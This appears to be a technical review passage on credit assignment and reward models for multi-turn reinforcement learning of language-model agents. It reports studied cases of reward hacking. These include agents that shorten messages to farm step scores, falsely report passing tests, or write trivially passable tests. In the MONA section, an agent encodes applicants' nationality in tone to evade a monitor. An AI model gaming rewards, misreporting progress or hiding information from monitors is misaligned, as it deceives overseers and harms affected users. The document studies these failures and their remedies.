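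Good turns score higher on average because they occur more often in successful episodes, but it takes a lot of data for this to show. Suppose one of two possible messages at turn 3 raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. Detecting this difference from outcomes alone takes about 800 episodes with each message. Longer episodes make this harder. If every turn contributes equally to the variation in outcomes, the other turns account for three quarters of the variation in a turn's score in a four-turn episode, and 95% in a twenty-turn episode. A training update also sums one term per turn, all multiplied by the same score, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

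### A failed episode, turn by turn

Suppose we could estimate an agent's chance of success after every turn. In this four-turn episode, the agent tries to fix a bug and fails.

| Turn | What the agent does | Chance before | Chance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the faulty function | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| 2 | Deletes a check that other code relies on | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Works around one of the new errors | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
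| 4 | Submits the program, which fails its tests | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The changes add up to −0.6, which is the outcome (0) minus the chance at the start (0.6). With a single score, all four turns would get −0.6, including the useful first one. When the changes are used as rewards, turn 2 gets most of the blame. This is a case of potential-based shaping, so the best policy stays the same.

The estimates may be wrong, so most algorithms also give each turn some credit for what happened later. If $\delta_t$ is the change at turn $t$, the credit is

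$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. When $\lambda = 0$, each turn gets only its own change. When $\lambda = 1$, each turn gets the outcome minus the estimate just before it, which gives −0.6, −0.7, −0.2 and −0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the credits are about −0.19, −0.58, −0.15 and −0.10. A low $\lambda$ relies on the estimates, and a high one relies on the actual outcome, including its luck. Ren and colleagues apply this formula to turns, so that credit shrinks once per turn instead of once per token. They then vary the credit among the tokens of a turn while keeping its average fixed.

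A change in the estimate also includes the effects of anything the environment did. If the test server had crashed after turn 2, the estimate might have fallen just as far even if the agent had made no mistake.

*AutoPSV* (2024) uses changes of this kind to label the steps of written solutions. It first trains a model to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. It then looks for the first step where the model's confidence drops sharply relative to its previous level. In the coding episode, the relative drops at turns 2, 3 and 4 are 71%, 50% and 100%. The largest drop comes at the end, when the chance of success was already low, which is a good reason to look for the first sharp drop rather than the largest.

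### Learning the value of a turn

The estimates can come from a value function, a network that learns to predict the return from each point in an episode. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, train one network to estimate $V(s)$, the value of the history so far, and another to estimate $Q(s,a)$, its value once the policy has sent message $a$. Their targets are

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s_t,a)\big]$$

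This is called temporal-difference learning, because it trains each estimate on the one after it. In the coding example, the failed test first lowers the value of submitting at turn 4, which lowers the estimate after turn 3, then the one after turn 2, and so on. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm then trains the model on the tokens of each message, with $Q - V$ as the reward for the whole message.

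The method needs only episodes with a final reward, and it can reuse episodes from earlier versions of the policy. On its test tasks, ArCHer was about 100 times as sample-efficient as methods that learn only from fresh data, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Errors typically arise because each estimate depends on the next, so a mistake about turn 3 becomes part of the target for turn 2. When the data are fixed, the networks also tend to overestimate the value of messages that the data don't contain.

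SAPO estimates value from the policy itself because a separate value network takes up a lot of memory. It reserves two vocabulary entries that the policy never generates and uses the difference between their scores as the value estimate. Liang and colleagues found that SAPO matched PPO's success rate in simulated household and shopping tasks, with 24.8% less peak memory and 23.1% less time per training iteration.

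Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, avoid a value network by learning only differences in value. Their method, REFUEL, works in four steps:

1. The current policy $\pi_k$ talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two different replies, $y$ and $y'$, to the same history $s$.
3. It continues the conversation to the end after each reply.
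4. A reward model scores the two finished conversations, $\tau$ and $\tau'$.

The new policy $\pi$ then minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_k(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_k(y' \mid s)}\right] - \big[r(\tau) - r(\tau')\big]\right)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. If the conversations score 0.9 and 0.5 and $\eta = 1$, the first reply's odds relative to the second should rise by a factor of about 1.5. The difference in scores is right on average, but any single pair also reflects the luck of everything that happened after the two replies.

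Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way, using REFUEL. GPT-4 compared its conversations with those of the original model in 500 test cases. The REFUEL model won 55.2% of comparisons at the first turn and 58.6% at the fifth. A 70-billion-parameter Llama without this training fell from 70.4% at the first turn to 55.4% at the fifth. A baseline that also trained on fresh conversations, but only on their last turn, reached 57.8% at the fifth turn, too close to REFUEL's result to separate the two. Averaged over all five turns, REFUEL won 56.6% of comparisons and the baseline won 54.2%.

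### Rewards from simulated future turns

CollabLLM's look-ahead reward, which Wu and colleagues estimate from simulated continuations, is the expected score of the whole conversation after reply $m_j$:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\, m_j,\, \text{future turns})\big]$$

A language model simulates a user who has a hidden goal, such as a document they want to end up with. The conversation's score $R^*$ has three parts: a task score from comparing the result with a reference solution, a penalty for making the user read and write a lot, and another language model's rating of engagement.

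The most informative comparison is with the same base model prompted to ask questions. Training raised BLEU similarity to the target document from 35.0 to 36.8, the pass rate on coding problems from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy on hard maths problems from 12.5% to 16.5%. These gains are modest, and the users were simulated.

Sampling eight continuations from every turn of a twenty-turn episode to its end takes 1,520 extra turns, so Wu and colleagues look only a few turns ahead. With a limit of two turns, the same episode needs about 300 extra turns.

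Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate. In the coding example, the difference between the first two estimates, 0.6 and 0.7, would have a standard error of about 0.24, so the method would probably detect the drop of 0.5 at turn 2 but not the gain of 0.1 at turn 1.

A simulated user that behaves differently from real users causes a more serious error. A simulator that answers every question makes questions look more valuable than they are. Real conversations can't correct this directly, because nobody can return a person to turn 3 to see how they would have responded to a different reply. For coding agents, continuing from turn 3 requires restoring files and programs to their state at that turn.

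### Critics that know the answer

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic, a model that scores the policy's turns during training. Because mistakes are easier to find with the answer at hand, the critic is given the reference solution, which the policy doesn't see.

In the main task, an agent writes a Python function of up to 50 lines for a simulated colleague who has described it only vaguely. The agent can ask questions for up to ten rounds, and the colleague can see the reference code when answering. The reward is 1 if the final function passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

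The critic learns an advantage $A_\theta$ for each turn from pairs of episodes on the same task, one of which earned a higher reward:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A_\theta(s_t^+,a_t^+,c) - \beta\sum_t A_\theta(s_t^-,a_t^-,c)\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the reference solution, and $+$ and $-$ mark the better and worse episodes. This is the Bradley-Terry loss for trajectory segments with $c$ as an additional input, which helps the critic learn from many pairs which turns mattered. To train the policy, Zhou and colleagues sample 16 possible messages at each turn, rank them with the critic, and apply direct preference optimisation (DPO) to pairs from the top and bottom halves.

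| Training method (Llama-3.1-8B) | Functions that pass all tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful episodes | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole episodes | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Without the reference solution, SWEET-RL did worse than comparing whole episodes, so dividing credit among turns helped only when the critic had enough information to do it well. The critic also needed enough data. With 3,000 training episodes, SWEET-RL still did worse than DPO on whole episodes.

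Giving the critic the answer can also make its rankings a poor guide to what was reasonable for the policy, which did not have the answer. In the Mercury example, a critic given the subject the user means would rank a correct guess above a clarifying question. The policy learns only from such rankings, which, like error-free comparisons of finished conversations, do not measure how much worse a wrong guess is. SWEET-RL still achieved a large gain on the programming task, but this problem could matter more where lucky guesses are common.

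### Process reward models for agents

Process reward models score intermediate steps. Researchers first used them widely for maths, where a step is usually right or wrong. A web search is harder to classify because one that finds nothing may still rule out a possibility. *AgentPRM* (2025) therefore scores an agent's step on promise, which is the probability of reaching the goal from there, and progress, which captures how consecutive steps build on each other. In the coding example, turn 1 scores 0.7 for promise and 0.1 for progress.

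Process reward models can be trained without a reward at the end of the episode. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes one method that learns from outcomes and another that learns from expert demonstrations alone. On household tasks, small models trained with the outcome-based method did better than strong GPT-4o baselines. The demonstration-based method came close to expert performance with significantly fewer trial episodes.

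Kim, In and colleagues (2026) examine in *PAIR* whether the agent's own internal activity could provide the step scores. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activity of a 7-billion-parameter model whether a step is correct. The probe needs labelled steps only once, before training. After that, it takes very little compute to run and needs no judge, simulated continuations or reference solution.

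Probes that read the model's hidden states worked well when all earlier steps were correct, but much less well after a mistake. To find out why, Kim and colleagues built a test set in which every history contained an error and the next step either fluently continued it or corrected it. The hidden-state probes scored at or below chance because they tended to rate continuing the error above correcting it. In the coding example, such a probe would probably rate turn 3, which works around the damage, above restoring the deleted check. Probes that read attention patterns, which show which parts of the text the model draws on, scored well above chance.

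PAIR starts with the hidden-state score and uses attention patterns to correct it. On ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, it rated a random correct step above a random incorrect one 81% of the time, compared with 77% for the simplest hidden-state probe. We can't infer from this modest improvement in classification how much better an agent trained on these scores would be.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

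If two attempts reach the same web page and then click different links, their outcomes provide direct evidence about the links. Group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO), from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), looks for such coincidences in the episodes that GRPO already collects. *State2State* (2026) gives the resulting credit as

$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega A^S(a_t)$$

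where $A^E$ is the usual advantage of the whole episode, $A^S$ compares the action with others taken from the same state, and $\omega$ sets the weight of that comparison.

Suppose three attempts reach the same page of search results. One opens the right product and succeeds, and the other two open the wrong one and fail. Ignoring discounting, the returns are 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. The step advantages are therefore 1.41 for the successful click and −0.71 for each of the other two clicks. GiGPO needs no value network, judge or additional episodes.

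The method needs states that repeat. If none do, $A^S$ is zero and the method becomes ordinary GRPO. A full transcript almost never repeats, so the designer has to decide what counts as the same state. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a function that tests whether two states match. If the function compares only the current web page, it will group an agent that has already checked the price with one that hasn't, even though the right click may be different for each.

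*SLEA-RL* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) groups observations that are merely similar, using a text-similarity threshold of 0.85. This finds more comparisons but makes false matches more likely. For example, two pages that differ only in the words "in stock" and "out of stock" could end up in the same group. The SLEA-RL agent did better on shopping tasks than one trained with GiGPO, but it also retrieved advice from earlier episodes at every step, so the looser matching may not be the reason.

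### Judgements and checkable outcomes

Most of these experiments measured success automatically, without asking anyone for an opinion.

| Method | Where the training signal comes from | Learned from judgements? |
|---|---|---|
| ArCHer | Task success, such as buying the right item | No |
| REFUEL | A reward model's score for the finished conversation | Yes |
| CollabLLM | A reference solution, a length penalty and a language model's rating | Partly |
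| SWEET-RL | Hidden tests, or similarity to a reference web page | No |
| PAIR | Labels marking single steps as correct or incorrect | Depends on who labels them |
| GiGPO | Task success | No |

An episode's outcome can be checkable even when the credit for each turn is not. In SWEET-RL, tests show whether the agent's function works, but a learned critic scores a question the agent asks at turn 3, and that critic can be wrong. GiGPO computes step scores directly from outcomes, though the scores depend on which states it treats as the same.

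All of these methods could also divide up a reward learned from people's judgements. SWEET-RL's loss, for example, requires only a label for which of two episodes was better, and a person could provide that. But good credit assignment can't correct a mistaken overall score. If a reward model overrates conversations that flatter the user, a method that traces the high score to the flattering turn will reinforce the flattery.

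### Whether step labels are needed

Step labels from people cost a great deal of effort, so it matters whether outcomes contain enough information without them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study this for a fixed dataset of $n$ episodes in which only the total reward is known. The learner chooses a step reward $\hat r$ whose sum over each episode best matches the recorded total. If $J(\pi)$ is a policy's true expected return and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its expected return under the learned reward, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

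$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some state more often than the policy that collected the data. If $C$ is 4, no combination of state and action is more than four times as common under the new policy.

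Surprisingly, totals are enough, even though errors in the step rewards could cancel within an episode. The proof relies on different routes passing through the same state. Suppose two beginnings, with errors $a$ and $b$, lead to a state that two endings, with errors $c$ and $d$, can follow. If the total error is near zero for all four combinations, then $a \approx b$ and $c \approx d$. The learned reward can still shift a fixed amount between the beginning and the end, but every route through that state gets the right total.

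Earlier analyses often required the data to cover whole trajectories, which is far more demanding than covering individual states and actions. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each action in a twenty-turn episode, that episode becomes about a million times as likely. The number of visits to any one state may rise much less, because other routes also lead there. Jia and colleagues conclude that, given good coverage of states and actions, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards. That can still be a lot more data, since keeping the bound the same for episodes twice as long takes eight times as much.

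The coverage condition is much harder to meet for conversations. If the state is the full transcript, only one path leads to each state, so covering states is as hard as covering whole trajectories. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models trained token by token, and the same applies to turns. Leaving irrelevant history out of the state would help, but only if the reward does not depend on what was left out.

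The result extends to comparisons of whole trajectories under the Bradley-Terry model, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of returns. The factor grows because when nearly all choices favor one trajectory, they give little information about how much higher its return is. If returns run from 0 to 5, the factor includes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

This result seems to conflict with Kausik and colleagues' combination lock example, where clicks made the search far shorter. In that example, however, the learner had to find the right combination in the first place, and a dataset of random attempts covers the correct six-digit sequence poorly, with a coverage coefficient of about a million. Step labels may therefore be most useful when the policy rarely succeeds, because outcomes then provide little information about how to succeed.

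### Which step score to use

Jia and colleagues also show which quantities make sound step rewards. For any reference policy $\mu$, the expected sum of its advantages under another policy $\pi$ is

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

Since $J(\mu)$ is a constant, the policy that maximises the sum of advantages also maximises the true return, even if $\mu$ is a bad policy.

This doesn't hold for $Q$-values, such as an estimated chance of success. Jia and colleagues prove this with an example, retold here as a coding task. At turn 1 an agent chooses between a proper repair and a quick patch, and at turn 2 it does the work well or badly. The reference policy chooses the repair and always does the work badly.

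| | Proper repair | Quick patch |
|---|---|---|
| True reward if done well | 1 | 2/3 |
| True reward if done badly | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sum of $Q$-values if done well | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
| Sum of advantages if done well | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy trained on the sum of $Q$-values chooses the patch and loses a third of the achievable reward, because the sum includes the patch's expected reward at turn 1 and its result again at turn 2. Advantages subtract the reward the agent could already expect, so they count each gain once.

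CollabLLM's scores are also $Q$-values. Adding them up over a conversation during training causes this double counting, but using them to rank replies to the same history does not.

### Collecting points without finishing the task

The main objection to learned step rewards is that a policy can earn them without completing the task. This happened in one version of SWEET-RL, whose critic normally scores a message by averaging a quantity over its tokens. When Zhou and colleagues used the sum instead, the trained agent wrote shorter and shorter messages, evidently because the step scores favoured short messages whether or not they helped. The agent's success rate fell to 3.6%, from 22.4% before any training.

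CollabLLM may show a milder form of reward hacking. In document editing, one version raised the interactivity rating from 46 to 92 out of 100, while similarity to the target document rose only from 32.2 to 36.8. Another version scored lower on interactivity (78) but higher on similarity (38.5). This isn't clear evidence of reward hacking, because interactivity was part of the reward on the grounds that users may value it for its own sake. But it shows that a policy can improve one part of a step score much more than it improves the result.

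One reply is to reward each turn for how much it changes the estimated chance of success, instead of for the estimate itself. Suppose the coding agent falsely reports after turn 2 that all tests pass, and the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.6. When the tests fail, it drops to 0. The changes are +0.4 and −0.6, which add up to −0.2, the same total the agent would have received without the false report. The changes always add up to the final outcome minus the starting estimate, even if the estimates in between are wrong.

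This protection works only if training includes later rewards in each turn's credit. With $\lambda = 0$, or when each turn is a separate bandit problem, the false report earns +0.4 and a later turn receives the penalty. The settings that reduce the noise from later turns therefore also give the most reward for a misleading estimate.

Another safeguard is to base step scores on what actually happened. REFUEL compares finished conversations, and GiGPO compares the returns of actions taken from matching states, so an agent can't gain by only appearing to make progress. Both methods still require an accurate final score, and GiGPO also requires states to be matched correctly. Adding a learned step score to the outcome reward protects less well, because a policy may give up some chance of success to earn step scores if they are large enough.

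Jia and colleagues' guarantee for advantages shows how accurate a learned step score would have to be. If the score's typical error is $e$ and the policy optimises the score perfectly, the loss of return is at most $2T\sqrt{C}\,e$, where $C$ now measures how well the critic's training data cover everything that any policy might do. With $T = 20$ turns, $C = 4$ and an error of 0.01 per turn, this limit is 0.8 on a task whose best possible return is 1. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the guarantee rules out very little unless the critic is extremely accurate.

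## Reward models in situations their training data did not cover

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data. A good result shows that the model is accurate on episodes like those produced by the policy that generated the data. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, and in a task with many steps the new policy also reaches new states. This mismatch between the data and the situations the new policy encounters is called distribution shift.

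Suppose that in 1% of recorded conversations, a support assistant spends every turn reading out a checklist. A checklist turn is worth 0, but the reward model gives it 5, perhaps because the few checklists in the data appeared in conversations that went well. If the model is right about everything else, its average error per turn is only 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. However, the policy can choose the checklist in every conversation, and over 20 turns it would then receive a reward of 100 for behavior whose true value is 0.

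Checklist turns are now 100 times as common as in the data, so the average error has grown from 0.05 to 5. In general, the error can grow by at most a factor of $C$, the coverage coefficient from Jia and colleagues' analysis. Training tends to make this factor large where the reward model is wrong, because it favours turns that the model overrates along with turns that deserve their scores.

Reward model errors do less damage in the bandit setting. If a reward model overrates every reply to 1% of the prompts, those prompts still make up 1% after training, because they come from the dataset. A policy can learn to give an overrated kind of reply to every prompt, but it receives the spurious reward once per episode instead of 20 times.

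### Comparisons from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues saw the effect in 2017, when they tried gathering all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, probably because an untrained Pong player loses almost every point, so early clips show many lost points and hardly any scored ones. This can happen even when every label is correct, and here a program with access to the true score supplied the labels.

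The timing of labels may also have mattered when people, rather than the program, supplied them. Contractors worked at uneven rates, so many of their answers could come from a narrow range of situations. Christiano and colleagues list this as one possible reason why human answers often worked slightly worse than the program's.

### Reward functions that train only one policy

Even when fresh comparisons keep a reward model useful for training one policy, the finished model may fail to train another. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by freezing the finished reward model and using it to train a new policy from scratch. Developers need this retraining to work if they want to reuse a reward model for a larger policy or with a better training algorithm.

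One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a program answering the comparisons. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how much the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons. With more training, the original policy ran better, but new policies trained on the frozen reward model ran worse. The trend held over ten runs of reward learning per setting, with five new policies per run.

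The comparison data may explain this result. The clips covered bad, middling and good running after one million training steps in total, but mostly good running after eight million. A new policy starts out flailing, and the second reward model was trained on few comparisons that would help it guide the policy from there to a run. The original policy had received useful guidance at that stage from an earlier version of the reward model, which later updates replaced. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and McKinney and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in small grid worlds.

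Another failure occurred in a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely left that room, so the data covered little of the outer room, and the reward network sometimes gave squares there a high reward for no reason. With a single network, some new policies did better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

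Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes. If one network gives a worthless state a reward of 5 and the other four give it 0, the average is 1. But if all five learned to overrate checklists from the same few conversations, and each gives the state 5, the average is still 5. McKinney and colleagues also caution that what works in such small experiments may not work at a larger scale.

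### What accuracy on the data guarantees

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, formally describe how an accurate reward model can lead to a bad policy. They start from a base policy, such as the chat model before reinforcement learning, and a learned or hand-written reward that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. A reward model that predicts well on new episodes from the base policy has this correlation. They call it reward hacking when a policy optimised for the learned or hand-written reward earns less true reward than the base policy did.

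Let $\rho$ be the correlation, and let $J(\pi)$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ be the average true and learned reward per step under policy $\pi$, with later steps discounted. Let $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. If $\pi$ does nothing that the base policy never does, then

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

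Here $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, the occupancy measure of $\pi$, is the share of time that $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The quantity $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) is large when combinations of state and action that were rare under the base policy are common under the new one.

In the checklist example, suppose the true rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The spurious 5 lowers the correlation between learned and true rewards to about 0.90, which would still satisfy most developers. The checklist policy raises the average learned reward by 4.95, or 4.43 standard deviations. Its $\chi^2$ is 99, so the formula subtracts 4.43 as well. It therefore guarantees an improvement of at least zero, which matches the policy's actual improvement of zero.

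A policy that stays closer to the data needs a much smaller gain in learned reward to guarantee a gain in true reward. For example, a policy that drops half of what the base policy does and does the other half twice as often has a $\chi^2$ of 1. With the same correlation, any gain in learned reward above 0.45 standard deviations is then enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that this kind of guarantee is hard to make in general.

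### What a drift penalty repairs

The usual drift penalty compares the action probabilities of the trained and reference policies, rather than the states they reach. This makes little difference for single responses, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in longer tasks almost no penalty of this type can guarantee a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

In the checklist example, the policy makes one unusual decision at the first turn and then behaves just as the reference model would in the middle of a checklist. Raising the probability of that decision from 1% to nearly 100% incurs a one-time penalty of about $4.6\beta$, but the policy collects the spurious reward 20 times. By the formula for the ideal policy in the first section, keeping checklists out of at least half of all conversations requires a $\beta$ of about 22, compared with 1.1 if the episode had only one turn. A $\beta$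 of 22 would also prevent most useful learning, since a real gain of one point per conversation would raise the odds of the better behaviour by only about 5%.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in occupancy between the trained policy and the base policy. They estimate these differences by training a second network to tell the two policies' steps apart. Their control tasks use hand-written rewards with a known flaw. In glucose monitoring, for example, the reward puts too much weight on saving insulin. If a policy gives slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

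| True reward | Traffic control (thousands) | Glucose monitoring (thousands) | Single chat responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | not tested |

For single responses, penalising occupancy is the same as penalising actions, so the last column compares only KL with $\chi^2$. The "true" reward in that column is a larger reward model. In glucose monitoring, the ordinary penalty prevented a disastrous result but did not improve on the base policy, while the occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible improvement.

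These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers could find only because they knew the true reward. Occupancy is also hard to use for conversations, because almost every transcript is a new state. A strict $\chi^2$ penalty would probably keep the policy almost unchanged.

The effectiveness of a KL penalty also depends on how rare very large reward errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can work well if the reward's error is light-tailed, meaning the probability of an error falls quickly with its size. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the base model. Suppose one response in 100 million has a spurious score of 10,000. A policy that produces it 1% of the time raises its average score by 100, with a KL divergence of only 0.13.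 With light tails, such a response would be so rare that producing it 1% of the time would require a far larger divergence. Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

### Fresh comparisons during training

If the policy starts to use checklists more often, new comparisons will contain more checklists, and raters can mark them down. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) argues for collecting new comparisons because a fixed dataset probably covers the responses of an improved language model very poorly. The Pong result and the gains that Ziegler and colleagues saw from new comparisons in summarisation support this.

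Some agent developers update the reward model in a similar way. According to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, the web agent WebRL trains its reward model on the current policy's trajectories. The survey still lists robustness under sustained optimisation as an open problem for AI judges.

Fresh comparisons help only if raters can see what is wrong with the new behaviour and their answers arrive before further training changes that behaviour. Judging long episodes is slow, so timely answers are harder to get for agents than for single replies.

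### Pessimism when the data are fixed

A developer who can't collect more comparisons can instead assume the lowest reward consistent with the data. Suppose a well-tested option has an estimated reward of 0.8, give or take 0.1, and a rarely tried one has 1.0, give or take 0.9. A pessimistic algorithm compares the low ends, 0.7 and 0.1, and picks the well-tested option. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the data then need to cover only one good policy, not every policy the algorithm might consider.

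Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to comparisons of trajectories. They keep the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all reward functions that explain the comparisons almost as well as the best one, and choose

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\,\big[J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_{\text{data}})\big]$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return under reward $r$ and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ produced one side of the comparisons. The subtraction is necessary because comparisons fix only differences in return. If three reward functions fit the data about equally well and give a checklist turn 5, 0 and −1, the policy must plan for −1. An average of the three would still give it 1.3.

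With enough data, the resulting policy performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, and with high probability it is no worse than $\pi_{\text{data}}$. But searching over policies and reward functions is computationally hard, so a practical version has to approximate the search.

Theoretical results differ on how much coverage this requires. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each state and action is not always enough, however many comparisons there are. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that such coverage is enough for their pessimistic algorithm. One difference is that Ren and Xie assume both trajectories in a pair come from the same policy, while Zhan and colleagues allow two different sources. How developers choose pairs may therefore matter as much as how many they collect.

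Under Ren and Xie's guarantee, the number of comparisons needed for a fixed permitted loss of return grows with the fourth power of episode length, so doubling the length requires 16 times as many comparisons. If the permitted loss also doubles, four times as many are required.

The guarantee also assumes that an episode's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, where each episode gets one label for its outcome. If the old policy gets each of 20 steps right half the time, about one episode in a million succeeds, and all the others get the same label. Any algorithm then needs at least 262,144 episodes to guarantee an expected loss below 1/8, where success is worth 1. Many agent tasks are partly like this, because one bad command can make the whole task fail.

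### A measurement in multi-turn training

Most of this evidence comes from robots, grid worlds and proofs. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, measured reward hacking in conversations. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. They used MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support conversations, as an outside check.

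In single-turn training, the policy wrote one reply to a recorded conversation. The learned reward rose throughout, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Starting one reply this way is harmless, and a reward model that scores replies one at a time cannot detect how often the policy does it.

Multi-turn training did not fix this, even though the reward model could read the policy's earlier replies and so could have penalised repetition. A language model played the patient, the policy wrote up to four replies, and the reward was their average score. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising.

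Some bad habits, such as stacking several questions in one reply, appeared in both versions. Much of the hacking therefore seems to have taken place within single replies, and the experiment doesn't show how much the new conversational states added to it. Episodes also had only four replies, which left little room for strategies whose benefits come late.

Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model on about 15,000 new pairs that marked the known bad habits as worse. A policy trained on the new model exploited it too, in mostly different ways. Neither failure could be predicted from the reward models' accuracy on test comparisons, which was almost the same for both (78.5% and 78.6%). This was a single update with automatically generated pairs, so we can't infer from it how well continual comparisons by psychologists would have worked.

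A list of penalties that changed during training did help. Every five steps, another language model looked for habits that the reward model seemed to reward and wrote a penalty for any new one. A judge then subtracted 0.5 from a reply's reward for each penalty that applied. In single-turn training, this raised the final MindEval score from 3.39 to 3.84, although the learned reward was slightly lower (0.92 against 1.00). The score also stayed high in multi-turn training. The method can only penalise habits that have already appeared and that another model identifies as bad.

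### Optimising one step at a time

A policy may also learn a plan whose separate steps all look acceptable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it multi-step reward hacking when an undesired strategy earns a high return and at least two of its steps were needed together, with neither sufficient alone. Their remedy, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on

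$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count, as if $\gamma$ were 0. All foresight comes from the overseer, who gives the approval without seeing what actually happens next. This resembles the training of chat models on raters' forward-looking judgements of single replies, which Knox and colleagues described, but here the purpose is safety.

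In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that trivial code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. With MONA and the same rewards, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. The agent no longer gained by writing tests that were easy to pass, because the test-writing step received no reward from the code-writing step.

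In another experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

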